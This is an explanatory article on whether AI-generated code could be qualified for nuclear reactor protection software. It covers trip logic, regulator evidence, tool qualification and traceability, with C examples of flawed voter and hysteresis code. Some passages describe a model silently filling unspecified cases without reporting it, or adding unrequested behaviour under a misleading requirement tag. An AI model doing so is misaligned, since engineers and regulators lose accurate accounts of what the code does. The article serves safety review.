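# Could AI-Generated Code Pass Nuclear Safety Software Qualification?

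## Reactor protection software and the evidence regulators ask for

A reactor protection system shuts a nuclear reactor down when plant measurements pass a safe limit. It compares sensor readings of quantities such as neutron flux, pressure and temperature with preset limits, and drops the control rods into the core when enough readings pass them. Engineers call this a trip. The system is rarely needed, but it must work when something else in the plant has already failed. Early power reactors used relays and analogue circuits to compare readings and decide when to trip. In newer and refitted plants, software does much of this, and an operator may rely on that software only after qualification, the process in which a regulator accepts evidence that the software is fit for its safety function.

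Language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer programs from written instructions, can write code of this kind. A regulator might not accept the code even if it works, because regulators also examine how it was developed and who developed it. Generated code here means source code that a model writes and engineers then freeze, review and compile like any other code, so no model runs in the plant.

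### A trip on the rate of change of neutron flux

One small trip function shows most of the difficulties. Neutron flux is the number of neutrons that cross a given area each second, and it rises and falls with the reactor's power. A very fast rise can mean that a control rod has shot out of the core, so designers may have the reactor trip on the flux's rate of change as well as its level.

Four channels take the measurements, each working separately from the others. A channel is a chain of detector, cable and processor that ends in a single output, here "trip" or "no trip". The processor calculates the rate of change, *r*, and compares it with a threshold. Because neutron readings are noisy, a single threshold would make the output flicker whenever *r* hovered near it. The designers therefore use hysteresis, which means the output switches to "trip" at an upper limit, *H*, and switches back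 at a lower limit, *L*.

- If *r* ≥ *H*, the output is "trip".
- If *r* ≤ *L*, the output is "no trip".
- If *L* < *r* < *H*, the output keeps its previous value.

If, for illustration, *H* is 10 percent per second and *L* is 8, successive readings of 7, 9, 10, 9 and 8 give no trip, no trip, trip, trip and no trip. A reading of 9 gives no trip on the way up but a trip on the way down, so the channel's output depends on earlier readings as well as the current one.

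A voter collects the four outputs. Each channel also sends a flag that marks its signal as invalid if, for example, the detector has lost power or the reading is physically impossible. The voter takes these flags into account.

| Channels marked invalid | Valid channels left | Trip votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 or 0 | none: the voter trips at once |

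With four valid channels, one that sends a false trip cannot shut the plant down alone, and two that have failed undetected cannot prevent a shutdown. A more cautious designer might count every invalid signal as a vote to trip, but then, with one channel invalid, a single false signal from another would shut the plant down unnecessarily. Both rules are defensible, so the specification has to state which one applies. It also has to define a channel's "previous value" at startup and when an invalid flag clears after an hour. The phrase "two out of four with hysteresis" specifies none of this, though the whole function may take only a page or two of code.

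### Random failures and systematic faults

Hardware wears out when, for example, a connector corrodes or a capacitor dries. This usually affects one channel at a time, so spare channels protect against it. Suppose each of four channels has a one in a hundred chance of having failed undetected when the plant needs it, and suppose these failures are independent. The trip then fails only if at least three channels have failed. The probability of that is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million, which is far lower than the one in a hundred chance that a single channel fails.

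Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning that a mistake is present in every copy from the day it is written and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of eleven regulators and technical support organisations, defines a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Replacing a processor with another of the same type running the same program therefore does not remove the fault.

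Suppose a programmer, or a model, writes the voter so that it always waits for two trip votes. It works correctly when at most one channel is invalid. With three channels invalid, it can never trip, because the one remaining channel has only one vote. The plant could run for decades before that combination arose. Installing a second, identical voter would protect against a burnt-out circuit board but not against this fault. The one-in-a-hundred figure from the earlier calculation has no equivalent here, because the copies do not fail independently. If one fails on a given history of inputs, so do all the others that receive the same history. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several channels or systems fail together from one shared cause, and copying a fault into each of them is an obvious way to produce one.

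Enough testing would find such things in the voter, though not necessarily elsewhere. Each of the four channels can send the voter "trip", "no trip" or "invalid", which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and a test bench can run all of them in under a second.

The channel is different because its output depends on what came before. The second edition of IEC 60880, an international standard for nuclear safety software that IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2009) reproduces, uses the term "signal trajectory" for the whole time history of inputs, internal states, equipment conditions and operator actions that determines an output. To calculate a rate from noisy data, the program has to smooth over several readings. If it keeps ten readings of 16 bits each, plus one bit that records the hysteresis, it has 2¹⁶¹ possible states, about 3 × 10⁴⁸. At a million tests a second, a complete test would take some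 10³⁵ years. The physics of the core rules out most of those states, but far too many remain to test, so testers have to sample. Sampling is less informative for software than for steel. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will hold eleven, but a program that is right for rates of 9.9 and 10.1 may be wrong at exactly 10 because somebody typed ">" instead of "≥".

Testing has a further limit that more computing time cannot remove. A tester checks the program's output against an expected value taken from the specification. If nobody thought about what happens when an invalid flag clears, that case has either no test or a test with the wrong expected value. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software makes the same point about claims that a class of dangerous events will occur less than once in so many hours. Anyone who makes such a claim is also claiming that somebody has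 identified the class completely. The task force says that in most practical cases experiment alone cannot establish safety. It adds that proving the code correct would not be enough either, since safety also depends on installation, calibration, maintenance and the behaviour of the plant around the computer.

### What counts as evidence

If testing the finished program is not enough to show that it is safe, other evidence is needed. The task force has been working out what that evidence should be since 1994, when two European Commission working groups set it up, and it published its first consensus document in 2000. Its eleven member organisations come from Belgium, Canada, China, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Their common position is that the safety demonstration, meaning all the arguments and evidence a licensee gives the regulator, must consider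 evidence of the adequacy of the product, the quality of the development process, and the competence and qualifications of the staff. Licensees can add convincing operating experience for software that existed before the project.

Product evidence concerns the software itself. For the flux-rate trip, it would include the specification, the source code, the results of the 81 voter tests, and any analysis showing that the arithmetic cannot overflow. The task force rates this evidence very highly because it considers the code the most accurate available description of what the software does. This appears to help the case for generated code, since an overflow analysis is equally valid whether an engineer or a model wrote the code.

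Process evidence is the record of how the work was done. It shows that reviewers checked the requirements before design began, that somebody closed each problem found in review, and that a late change to *H* led to new verification. The task force asks about the process *actually executed*, so a good plan does not count unless the records show that people followed it. It is far less clear what a good process looks like when a model drafts the code, which is much of the difficulty with generated code.

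Evidence about staff competence covers everyone in the lifecycle, including the people who verify the software and those who analyse its safety. An engineer has a degree, a training record and perhaps twenty years on similar systems, while a model has benchmark scores, which measure something different. The common position covers all phases, including writing the code, which makes it harder for a project to argue that only the competence of the people who specify and check the code matters.

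A pile of all three is still not a demonstration. The task force warns that evidence gathered in different directions, and left unconnected, may fail to establish any property of the system convincingly. Each item has to support a stated claim, and an argument has to show why it does. For example:

- *Claim:* the voter trips whenever three or four channels are invalid.
- *Evidence:* the results of the 81 tests.
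- *Argument:* the voter keeps no memory between cycles, so the 81 combinations exhaust its behaviour.

People often forget to write down the argument, and here that argument could be false. It depends on the voter having no memory. If the programmer had added a delay to filter out momentary flags, the voter would have a memory, and the same 81 results would prove much less.

Two other common positions affect the use of generated code. The first requires the licensee and the regulator to agree on a safety demonstration plan at the start of the project. The plan must identify what types of evidence the project will produce, how and when it will produce them, and what each contributes. A team that decided halfway through to let a model write the trip logic would be changing the agreed basis of its case. The second requires the demonstration to take account of all available evidence that might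 count against a claim, such as failed tests and unfavourable analyses. This might include the wrong versions of a function that a model produced before the accepted one, so a careful project would keep them.

### How much weight the common position has

Common positions use "shall" for requirements that the members unanimously agree a licensee needs to satisfy. These requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient. Another practice may occasionally be acceptable instead, though the members expect it would be hard to justify. Recommended practices use "should". Most members support these practices, but not all apply them systematically, and some began as proposed common positions on which the members could not agree.

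The task force describes its document as an account of technical agreement among experts, not a standard or a set of international regulations, and states that it does not replace national policy. Nothing in it is legally binding, even where it uses "shall". The document is influential because the task force's members routinely use it to assess real systems. A licensee who ignored it in one of the nine countries would have a hard time making their case.

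The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has sent staff to the task force's meetings since 2009 without becoming a member. It reprints the document but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use. The latest American printing, *An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (Birla, 2026), came out in May 2026 with two added appendices to help NRC staff use it as a technical reference for future guidance. It contains the 2022 revision, but the task force has since rewritten several chapters, including those on tools, organisational requirements, formal methods and independent assessment, which a case for generated code would rely on.

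### Safety classes and the map of standards

Not all software in a nuclear plant faces these demands in full. The usual scheme sorts functions into categories by their importance to safety, then assigns each system a class according to the functions it performs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes most of the standards used outside the United States, has categories A, B and C for functions and classes 1, 2 and 3 for systems. The task force uses a simpler division that roughly matches the IEC scheme, with safety systems, safety related systems and systems not important to safety.

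| IEC function category | Task force's class of system | IEC software standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety system | IEC 60880 |
| B | Safety related system | IEC 62138 |
| C | Safety related system | IEC 62138 |

A safety system shuts the reactor down safely, removes the remaining heat from the core, or limits the consequences of the accidents that the designers had to plan for. The flux-rate trip is a category A function in a safety system. The code that decides whether a signal is invalid is also one, because the task force assigns the highest class to any software in a safety system that must detect that system's own failure. When a system performs functions of several categories, the highest category sets the requirements. Regulators relax some demands for the lower classes.

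IEC 61513 is the top-level standard in the IEC series and sets general requirements for instrumentation and control systems as a whole. Its third edition, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2026), replaced the 2011 edition in June 2026. Beneath it, IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions from requirements through to operation, and IEC 62138, in its 2018 edition, covers software for categories B and C. The second edition of IEC 60880, from 2006, is still in force, and Europe adopted it without changes as EN 60880:2009. A joint IEC and IEEE edition was at the committee draft stage in 2025, and the new IEC 61513 already refers to it as under preparation. The age of the 2006 text matters a little less because its drafters expected software methods to change, wrote about principles more than particular technologies, and expected assessors to judge new techniques against those principles.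 The task force does not endorse industrial standards in general, but it includes every "shall" of IEC 60880 in its requirements for safety systems.

American practice relies on standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 603 gives criteria for safety systems, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for the programmable digital devices inside them. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) states that federal regulation makes the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 binding on applications filed since May 1999, while many older plants may instead meet its predecessor, IEEE 279. Standards that IEEE 603 only cites are not mandatory, but following one that the NRC has endorsed in a regulatory guide, such as IEEE 7-4.3.2, is one acceptable way to meet the rules.

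That December 2025 document proposed replacing the 1991 edition with the 2018 edition. The 2018 edition adds a clause on common-cause failure, and the NRC proposed making only the clause's first sentence binding. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 26 October 2026 as the date for the final rule, and by September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's schedule (2026) listed 30 October. The rule was to take effect 30 days after publication. If the NRC kept to that schedule, the 2018 edition has applied since the end of November 2026. Otherwise the 1991 edition still governs, so an applicant needs to check which applies. A petition from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, would go further by deleting the paragraph that makes IEEE 603 compulsory (NRC, 2025). NRC's *Petition for Rulemaking Dockets for 2025* still listed the petition as open in August 2026.

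These details reflect a difference in regulatory style. American rules have traditionally been prescriptive. The regulation names the standard, sometimes even its correction sheet, and an applicant complies or seeks an exemption. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals. The licensee must show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and must choose and defend the standards it uses. For software, it offers two kinds of evidence, one about how the developers made it and one from independent checks on the result. The task force sees weaknesses in both styles. Compliance with rules often fails, by itself, to show convincingly that a system is safe enough, and a goal-based case is only as good as the completeness and coherence of its initial goals. The difference between the styles is also narrowing. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*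 (2026) describes a rule proposed in July 2026 that would let applicants offer risk-informed or performance-based alternatives to fixed criteria, and would add a second, optional quality assurance route beside the one in use since 1970. The NRC's chairman expected the final version to reach the commission around the turn of the year. Regulators would probably consider generated code more readily under goals than under rules written before it existed, but applicants would be less certain what evidence would be enough.

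### Fixed code and models in the plant

AI-generated code and an AI model operating in the plant pose different problems. Once engineers have compiled and frozen the flux-rate trip, it is an ordinary program. The same history of readings always gives the same output, a reviewer can read every line, and the reactor does not depend on the model that drafted the code. If a neural network judged whether the flux was rising too fast, the decision would come from many learned numerical weights, and no line of source code would state the threshold. A reviewer would have nothing comparable to read, and it would be unclear what much of the standards' requirements for source code applied to.

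In the introduction to its common position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software mentions artificial intelligence, alongside robotics and autonomous systems, and states that the common positions remain applicable as such technologies are considered for use in nuclear plants. That remark fits the neural network in the protection system better than the frozen program. The Task Force's definition of software is more useful for generated code. It includes development tools as far as they affect the dependability of the final running program or could supply evidence about it. A model used to write the voter has plainly affected its dependability, though it is less obvious that "tool" is the right word for the model.

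## Is the model a tool, an author or a supplier?

Nuclear regulators ask for different evidence about the tools a project uses, the engineers who write its software and the companies that supply it. A language model that drafts the code for the flux-rate trip resembles all three in some ways, so the project and its regulator need to agree which rules apply before anyone can plan the evidence. Under the common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, the duties would be roughly as follows.

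| If the model counts as | Who owes the evidence | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The model's developer | Quality assurance records, notices of known anomalies |
| A tool | The project | Validation of the tool, analysis of its possible faults and of version changes |
| An author | The engineer's employer | Proof that the engineer who adopts the code is competent |
| An author | The project | Full verification, as for any new code |
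| A supplier | The company that delivers the code | Safety policy, clear responsibilities, enough staff, proven competence in developing such systems |

The answer also affects how much checking the code needs. A project with a strong enough case can use a tool's output without further review, but it must always review an engineer's code.

### How existing code generators work

Nuclear projects already use programs that write safety code. One is the code generator for TELEPERM XS, Framatome's platform for reactor instrumentation and control. *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026) describes how it works. An engineer picks function blocks from a menu of more than 100 qualified types, places them on a diagram and draws lines for the signals between them. For the flux-rate trip, one block might calculate the rate, another might apply the two limits, and a third might vote.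 The generator then writes C code that consists almost entirely of calls to those ready-made blocks and assignments that carry one block's output to the next block's input. A compiler turns the C into machine code. Framatome lets no one intervene between the diagram and the machine code.

A separate program compares the C code with the diagram. It confirms that:

- both contain the same blocks;
- both contain the same signals, with the same sources and destinations;
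- the code calls each block before any block that uses its output.

The order matters because the program repeats all its calculations in a cycle, typically every 50 milliseconds. If the code called the voter before the blocks that feed it, the voter would use results from the previous cycle. Framatome made the checking program fully different from the generator, including its programming language, so that the two would not share a fault. Since version 4.5 the platform has also used CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

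SCADE, another system with nuclear users, takes a similar approach. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, in *Scade 6*, describe its input language and its code generator, KCG. Every construct in the language has a mathematical definition. A signal is a sequence of values, one for each cycle, and `pre x` means the value of `x` in the previous cycle. An engineer could write the trip's hysteresis as:

`trip = if r >= H then true else if r <= L then false else pre trip`

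On the first cycle there is no previous value, so `pre trip` is undefined. Before writing any code, KCG checks for wrong data types, signals that are not available when needed, circular dependencies and undefined starting values. The last check rejects the equation above. The engineer has to replace `pre trip` with `false -> pre trip` or `true -> pre trip`, where the word before the arrow sets the value for the first cycle. KCG therefore requires the engineer to choose a startup value, which the phrase "two out of four with hysteresis" does not specify, but it cannot check whether the engineer chose the safer one.

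This precision makes it possible to qualify KCG. Its developers wrote down the rules for valid input and for each step of the translation, built the generator from those rules, and had an independent team test it against them. The generator has about 50,000 lines of code. The rules for valid input fill about a hundred pages, and the detailed design fills more than a thousand. KCG had no computer-checked proof of correctness when Colaço and colleagues described it, and their hand-written formalisation left out some important parts. It had nevertheless been used in about a hundred avionics systems of the most critical class. Assessors have accepted KCG without a full proof, so it would be unfair to require one for a language model.

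Both generators start from a diagram or equations that a person has already made precise. AREVA NP, which supplied TELEPERM XS at the time, told the NRC that it tests generated code by simulation even though the generator is qualified, partly to show that engineers have translated the functional requirements into diagrams without errors. A qualified generator cannot prevent these errors, because they happen before it runs. A language model that works from written requirements takes over the engineers' step as well as the coding.

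### What the common position requires of tools

The task force defines a transformation tool as one that turns a work product into another, usually less abstract, work product. Compilers and code generators are examples. A model that produces C code from a written requirement fits that definition. A model that completes half-typed lines in an editor is closer to a service tool, a category in which the task force includes text editors. The same model can belong to either category, depending on how the team uses it.

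Clause 1.5.3.2 of the common position bases the level of qualification for a tool on the tool's effect on the final software and on how well other tools or processes would catch the faults it introduces. A program that formats comments needs very little qualification, while a compiler needs a great deal if nobody examines the machine code it produces. A language model that writes trip logic has a large effect on the software, so a project can limit the qualification required only by showing that later steps would catch the model's faults.

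Other clauses are harder to apply to a language model. Clause 1.5.3.4 requires the maker's quality assurance documents to be available to the regulator. For a model, these would presumably have to cover how the developer selected the training data, controlled the training and tested each change. AI companies publish test results for their models but keep much of this information secret. A project that downloads an open-weight model gets a copy it can keep, but not these records.

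If the safety demonstration depends on a tool and the project considers a different version of it, Clause 1.5.3.5 requires an analysis of what has changed and how this affects the demonstration. A compiler's developers can list the functions they altered, but retraining a language model can alter billions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out from the new weights how the generated code will differ. The project could run the same requests through both versions and compare the results, but that would cover only the requests it tried.

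A tool's users must also understand its built-in assumptions and limits, and for a transformation tool they must identify the kinds of faults it could introduce. The generator in TELEPERM XS might leave out a signal or call two blocks in the wrong order, and Framatome's checking program looks for those faults. A language model could make almost any mistake a programmer could, including misunderstanding the requirement. The model's developer would also have to tell users about every anomaly it discovered. This is practical for a compiler with a few dozen known bugs, but a model with millions of users produces wrong code every day.

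For safety systems, clause 1.5.3.7 allows only tools that the project has validated to the level their effect demands. The task force recommends four ways to do this:

- inspect the tool's output;
- run the output on the target computer or a simulator;
- certify that the tool correctly processes every valid statement of a programming language, and every combination of statements;
- rely on enough operating experience with suitable patterns of use.

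A project could inspect and run the code a language model writes, but it could not certify the model against every valid English statement, because no list of them exists. Operating experience would be hard to collect because developers replace their models so often. Years of success in writing website code would also be weak evidence that a model can write reactor trip code.

A project that uses a validated transformation tool must still verify the code and validate it on the target system. Clause 1.5.3.8 allows the project to omit further review of the tool's output only with a special justification. This must include evidence that the tool accepts only syntactically valid input and preserves its meaning through to the last stage of output.

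### Why a language model fails both conditions

KCG has a good case under clause 1.5.3.8. A language model that takes its requirements in English does not, for the following reasons.

1. To accept only valid input, a tool needs a grammar that separates valid input from invalid, and it must refuse everything the grammar excludes.
2. English requirements have no such grammar, and a language model will write code from almost any text, including a requirement that contradicts itself.
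3. The model therefore fails the condition on valid input.
4. A tool can preserve the meaning of its input only if the input has a definite meaning.
5. English requirements often do not, as the gaps in "two out of four with hysteresis" show.
6. Where the meaning is definite, the evidence still has to cover all valid input. No written rules connect a model's input to its output, so the evidence would have to come from tests, which cover only a sample.
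7. The model therefore also fails the condition on meaning.

If all text counts as valid input for a language model, the model automatically meets the condition on valid input. But the condition on preserving meaning then becomes harder to meet, because it applies to every text, including contradictions and nonsense.

KCG rejects an undefined starting value every time, because its developers wrote a rule that does so. A good model can also point out gaps in a specification, but it learns to do this from training examples and may miss some. When prompted to write the flux-rate trip, it may well return a question about what the output should be at startup. This is useful, and a team should probably encourage it. But the same model may then fill in what happens when an invalid flag clears, without reporting that this was unspecified.

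KCG's developers relied on testing too, but their tests followed written rules for each construct in the language, so an assessor could see which rules the tests had covered. A language model has no comparable list of rules, so Step 6 is also less unfair than it may seem.

The most promising reply is to have engineers write the requirement in a formal notation, with a parser that rejects anything that breaks its grammar. The model would then write the code, and a separate program would check it against the requirement and reject whatever it could not confirm. This might meet both conditions, because the evidence would concern the parser and the checking program, and how the code was produced would hardly matter. The engineers would still have to specify every case precisely before the model began, including startup values and invalid flags, so the model would save them only the coding.

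A project can still use a language model, but it cannot skip the review of what the model produces from English requirements.

### Repeatability and preservation of meaning

People sometimes suggest that a model would qualify more easily if it always gave the same answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can lead to different code. A team can make the output repeatable by keeping a fixed copy of the weights and always taking the most probable token, provided the computer also does its arithmetic in the same order each time.

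This makes the model repeatable, which is different from preserving meaning. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give a formal definition of a compiler that preserves meaning. Write Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) when the compiler accepts the source program *S* and produces the output *C*, and *S* ≈ *C* when the two behave in the same way. The requirement is then:

For all *S* and *C*, if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*), then *S* ≈ *C*.

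In the same notation, repeatability means that if one run gives Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*₁) and another gives Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*₂), then *C*₁ = *C*₂. This compares the outputs only with each other, not with *S*. If *S* is a paragraph of English, the meaning of *S* ≈ *C* is also unclear, because the paragraph may not define a behaviour for every input.

If a repeatable model mistranslates the voter requirement into code that always waits for two trip votes, it will make the same mistake on every run, so repeating the run adds no evidence that the code is correct. A tool can also preserve meaning without being repeatable. The generator in TELEPERM XS has to call each block before the blocks that use its output, but it can call two independent blocks in either order. If it chose the order at random, its C code would vary from run to run, and the checking program could correctly accept every version.

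Repeatability is still useful. An investigator who finds a fault in the voter can rerun the request, vary the wording and see what caused it. A team can compare two versions of a model without random variation confusing the results. Repeatability matters less for the code in the plant, because engineers have already frozen it and don't need to generate it again.

### The model as an author

The project could treat the model's output like a programmer's draft, since somebody has to review it anyway. Human programmers would also fail the conditions in clause 1.5.3.8, because they accept vague requirements and nobody can show that their code always preserves the intended meaning. Regulators accept human code partly because of the verification that follows. Generated code would go through all of the same verification.

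Deciding who counts as the author is harder. Clause 1.6.3.2 requires each organisation to define the competence its personnel need for their tasks and to keep evidence that they have it. The project must also document who is responsible for what. A model is not a member of staff and cannot be held responsible, so an engineer would have to take responsibility for the code as its author. This engineer would need to be competent to write the voter unaided, and would read every line and answer questions about the code. They could not also be its independent verifier.

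Adopting a model's code may not be as good as writing it. An engineer who writes the voter has to decide what happens when three channels are invalid, but one who reads a plausible voter may approve it without noticing that a decision was needed. The project could reduce this risk by having the engineer write down the intended result for each case before seeing the model's code.

The clauses on tools still apply if the project calls the model an author. The task force counts programs that people use to produce or modify software as tools, and clause 1.5.3.1 requires a project to determine the qualification requirements for all of them. A regulator could still ask for the developer's quality records. Under the same clause, the project applies the other requirements "accordingly", which leaves some room to argue that full verification of the code makes those records less important. The project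 would do well to settle this in the safety demonstration plan before the model writes any code.

### The model as a supplier

A model cannot sign a contract, so the supplier would have to be a company. Under clause 1.6.3.1, only companies with demonstrable competence in developing systems may contribute to any stage of the development lifecycle. Each supplier must show that it has documented responsibilities, adequate resources, competent staff and a written safety policy that covers its work on the system. An AI company's safety policy usually deals with misuse of its models or harm the models themselves might cause, and does not normally cover the development of a reactor trip system.

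Selling access to a model probably does not make a company a supplier in this sense. The common position sets separate duties for toolmakers, and a compiler's maker does not become responsible for every program compiled with it. If a company instead took the requirements for the flux-rate trip and delivered finished code, it would clearly be a supplier, whether its staff wrote the code by hand or used a model. If they used a model, the company would still have to decide whether to treat it as a tool or an author, and its customer's regulator could ask about that choice.

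The project could not avoid the requirements for new software by calling the delivered code pre-existing software. The task force's alternative rules for pre-existing software do not apply to software under development. They also require the software to have been developed with good engineering practice, and the task force expects the demonstration to be harder in many cases than for new software.

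### Tool classes in other industries

The railway industry has begun to address AI tools directly. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716 (NEK, *Railway Applications*, 2023), replaced EN 50128. It sorts tools into classes T1, T2 and T3, as does IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024) explains the classes.

| Class | Possible effect on the running code | Examples |
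|---|---|---|
| T1 | None, directly or indirectly | Text editor, requirements tool that cannot generate code |
| T2 | May fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one | Static analyser, test coverage tool |
| T3 | May contribute to the running code, so can introduce a fault | Optimising compiler |

A TÜV certificate classifies KCG 6.6 as a T3 tool. iTeh's *Railway Applications* presents an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, which notes that tools in all three classes can incorporate AI techniques. The classes depend on what a tool does, so the same language model would be a T3 tool when it wrote the voter, a T2 tool when it wrote the voter's tests and perhaps a T1 tool when it tidied the requirements. The T1 label could be falsely reassuring. EL-Sayed points out that IEC 61508 requires no qualification or risk analysis for T1 tools, even where their errors could affect safety. If the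 model dropped the sentence about three invalid channels while tidying the requirements, an engineer could write a dangerous voter as a result.

The draft amendment lists generating code from natural-language specifications as one use of generative AI. It also clarifies that a table restricting AI in the architecture of running software does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. For cloud tools whose models, data or outside services keep changing, it advises users to record and manage the versions, with the vendor's help if necessary, and to consider keeping local copies in case the tool disappears or changes significantly. Following this advice helps a team find out later which model it used, but does not make the model's code more likely to be correct.

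The amendment adds no technical requirements, and it is not yet in force. European standards bodies had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and iTeh gives April 2027 as the expected publication date. A nuclear project could cite it as a sign that another industry sees no reason to exclude AI tools, though a nuclear regulator would not have to give it any weight.

IEC 61508 itself is changing. Voting on the third edition of its software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the new edition adds requirements for tools. In the draft that EL-Sayed describes, tools that generate code face four levels of demand. Where the safety impact is highest, the level depends on how users would detect the tool's errors:

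- level 1 if they would detect them on the tool's direct input or output;
- level 3 if they would detect them only on data derived from these;
- level 4 if they have neither means of detection.

At level 4, the draft highly recommends evidence about the tool's architecture and the testing of its modules. It is unclear what such evidence would be for a neural network. At level 1, the highly recommended items are a usage plan, a classification and user documentation, which a project could provide for a language model. The scheme follows the same reasoning as the task force's clause 1.5.3.2, but with explicit levels. A project might qualify a language model under it if the project had a convincing check on the source code, but almost certainly not otherwise.

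The international guidance on AI and functional safety is less encouraging. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that covers both AI used only during development and AI inside a running system. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods were known for class III when the report came out. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III. The draft scope of the new IEC 61508, as given by the British standards body BSI, covers class I, and covers class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series on AI and functional safety. That series is to include AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, but according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, its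 third part was still a committee draft in April 2026.

Aviation has a standard for qualifying tools, DO-330, whose most demanding level is TQL-1. Ansys, which makes SCADE, sells a kit of evidence to qualify KCG at that level. But DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, requires qualification only if a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. An aviation project that fully verified its generated code could therefore use an unqualified model to write it. The nuclear common position has no such general exception, so a nuclear project that fully verified its generated code would still have to agree with its regulator on how much evidence to provide about the model.

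## Traceability from requirements to generated code

A project that reviews every line of generated code needs requirements to review it against. Traceability means recorded links, in both directions, between each requirement and the corresponding design, code and tests. An engineer should be able to start from the hysteresis rule for the flux-rate trip and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it.

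The common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires that engineers be able to trace code to the software requirements and verify it against them. Each test result must also be traceable to a requirement. The task force also says that a design should cover every requirement and contain nothing unnecessary.

People use the word "traceability" for three different things:

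- a *link*, which records that certain lines of code answer a certain requirement;
- a *justification*, which gives reasons to believe that those lines satisfy it;
- an *absence of extras*, meaning that the code does nothing that no requirement asks for.

A project can have a complete set of links without either of the others. This matters for generated code because a language model can write links easily.

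### The hysteresis requirement

Suppose the specification numbers the hysteresis rule REQ-12. A model might write this in C:

```c
/* REQ-12: trip with hysteresis */
if (r >= H)      trip = true;
else if (r <= L) trip = false;
```

It might also write this:

```c
/* REQ-12: trip with hysteresis */
trip = (r >= H);
```

Both versions have the same link, so a program that checks links would accept both, but the second has no hysteresis. With *H* at 10 percent per second and *L* at 8, the second version drops the trip when the rate falls from 10 to 9. A tester who only raised the rate to 10 would pass both versions.

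The justification for the first version is an argument by cases. If *r* is at least *H*, the first branch sets `trip`. If *r* is at most *L*, the second branch clears it. Between the limits neither branch runs, so `trip` keeps its value. The argument also depends on three facts that these lines don't establish. *H* must be greater than *L*, `trip` must keep its value from one cycle to the next, and no other code may write to it. If the programmer declares `trip` as an ordinary local variable, its value is lost at the end of each cycle and the argument fails, even though the linked lines are the same. The justification therefore has to cover more code than the linked lines.

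An extra could look like this, placed just before the comparison:

```c
if (r > 50) r = last_r;   /* REQ-12: reject noise spikes */
```

No requirement calls for a spike filter. If a control rod shot out of the core and the rate jumped from 2 to 80 percent per second, the processor would go on comparing 2 with *H*, and neither this channel nor the other three, which run the same code, would trip. The line replaces an out-of-range value with an old one without reporting it. It looks like good practice because the task force wants safety software to check for such values, but the task force also wants the software to report them.

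### The invalid-signal requirement

Let REQ-15 be the voting table, which sets how many trip votes the voter needs as channels become invalid. A model might write:

```c
/* REQ-15: votes needed when channels are invalid */
needed = (valid >= 3) ? 2 : 1;
trip = (votes >= needed);
```

Here `valid` is the number of valid channels and `votes` is the number of those that vote to trip. The code handles the first three rows of the table correctly, but in the last row it waits for a vote when it should trip at once. It gives the right answer in 76 of the 81 combinations. The other five are the case where all four channels are invalid and the four cases where three are invalid and the fourth reports "no trip".

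If the whole table has one requirement number, its link to the code looks complete even though no lines implement the last row. Numbering the rows separately, from REQ-15.1 to REQ-15.4, means somebody has to name the lines that implement REQ-15.4. Splitting requirements this finely takes little effort and exposes such omissions, provided that whoever fills in the links is willing to leave a gap.

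The 81 tests justify a corrected voter only while it has no memory, so an extra feature such as a delay on invalid flags would undermine that justification.

### Unintended functions

An unintended function is software behaviour that no requirement specifies. The task force expects a safety demonstration to include claims that the system has no behaviour outside its specification, or that any such behaviour will be detected and its consequences limited. It also treats unused code, unspecified functions and unspecified variables as possible security vulnerabilities. Designers may add a useful feature partway through a project, but they must write it into the requirements and test it fully. For the spike filter, the project would have to delete the line or propose it as a requirement, which a nuclear engineer would presumably reject.

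Tests that follow the requirements find extra code only by chance. A tester working from REQ-12 might try rates from 7 to 12 and never reach 50. It helps to write the tests from the requirements alone, run them, and list the lines that never ran, which here would include the assignment `r = last_r`.

The common position requires tests to exercise every line, so a project has to measure line coverage anyway. A tester who sees the unexecuted assignment should ask which requirement needs it. Adding a test with *r* at 60 and taking the expected result from the code would improve the coverage figure but hide the problem.

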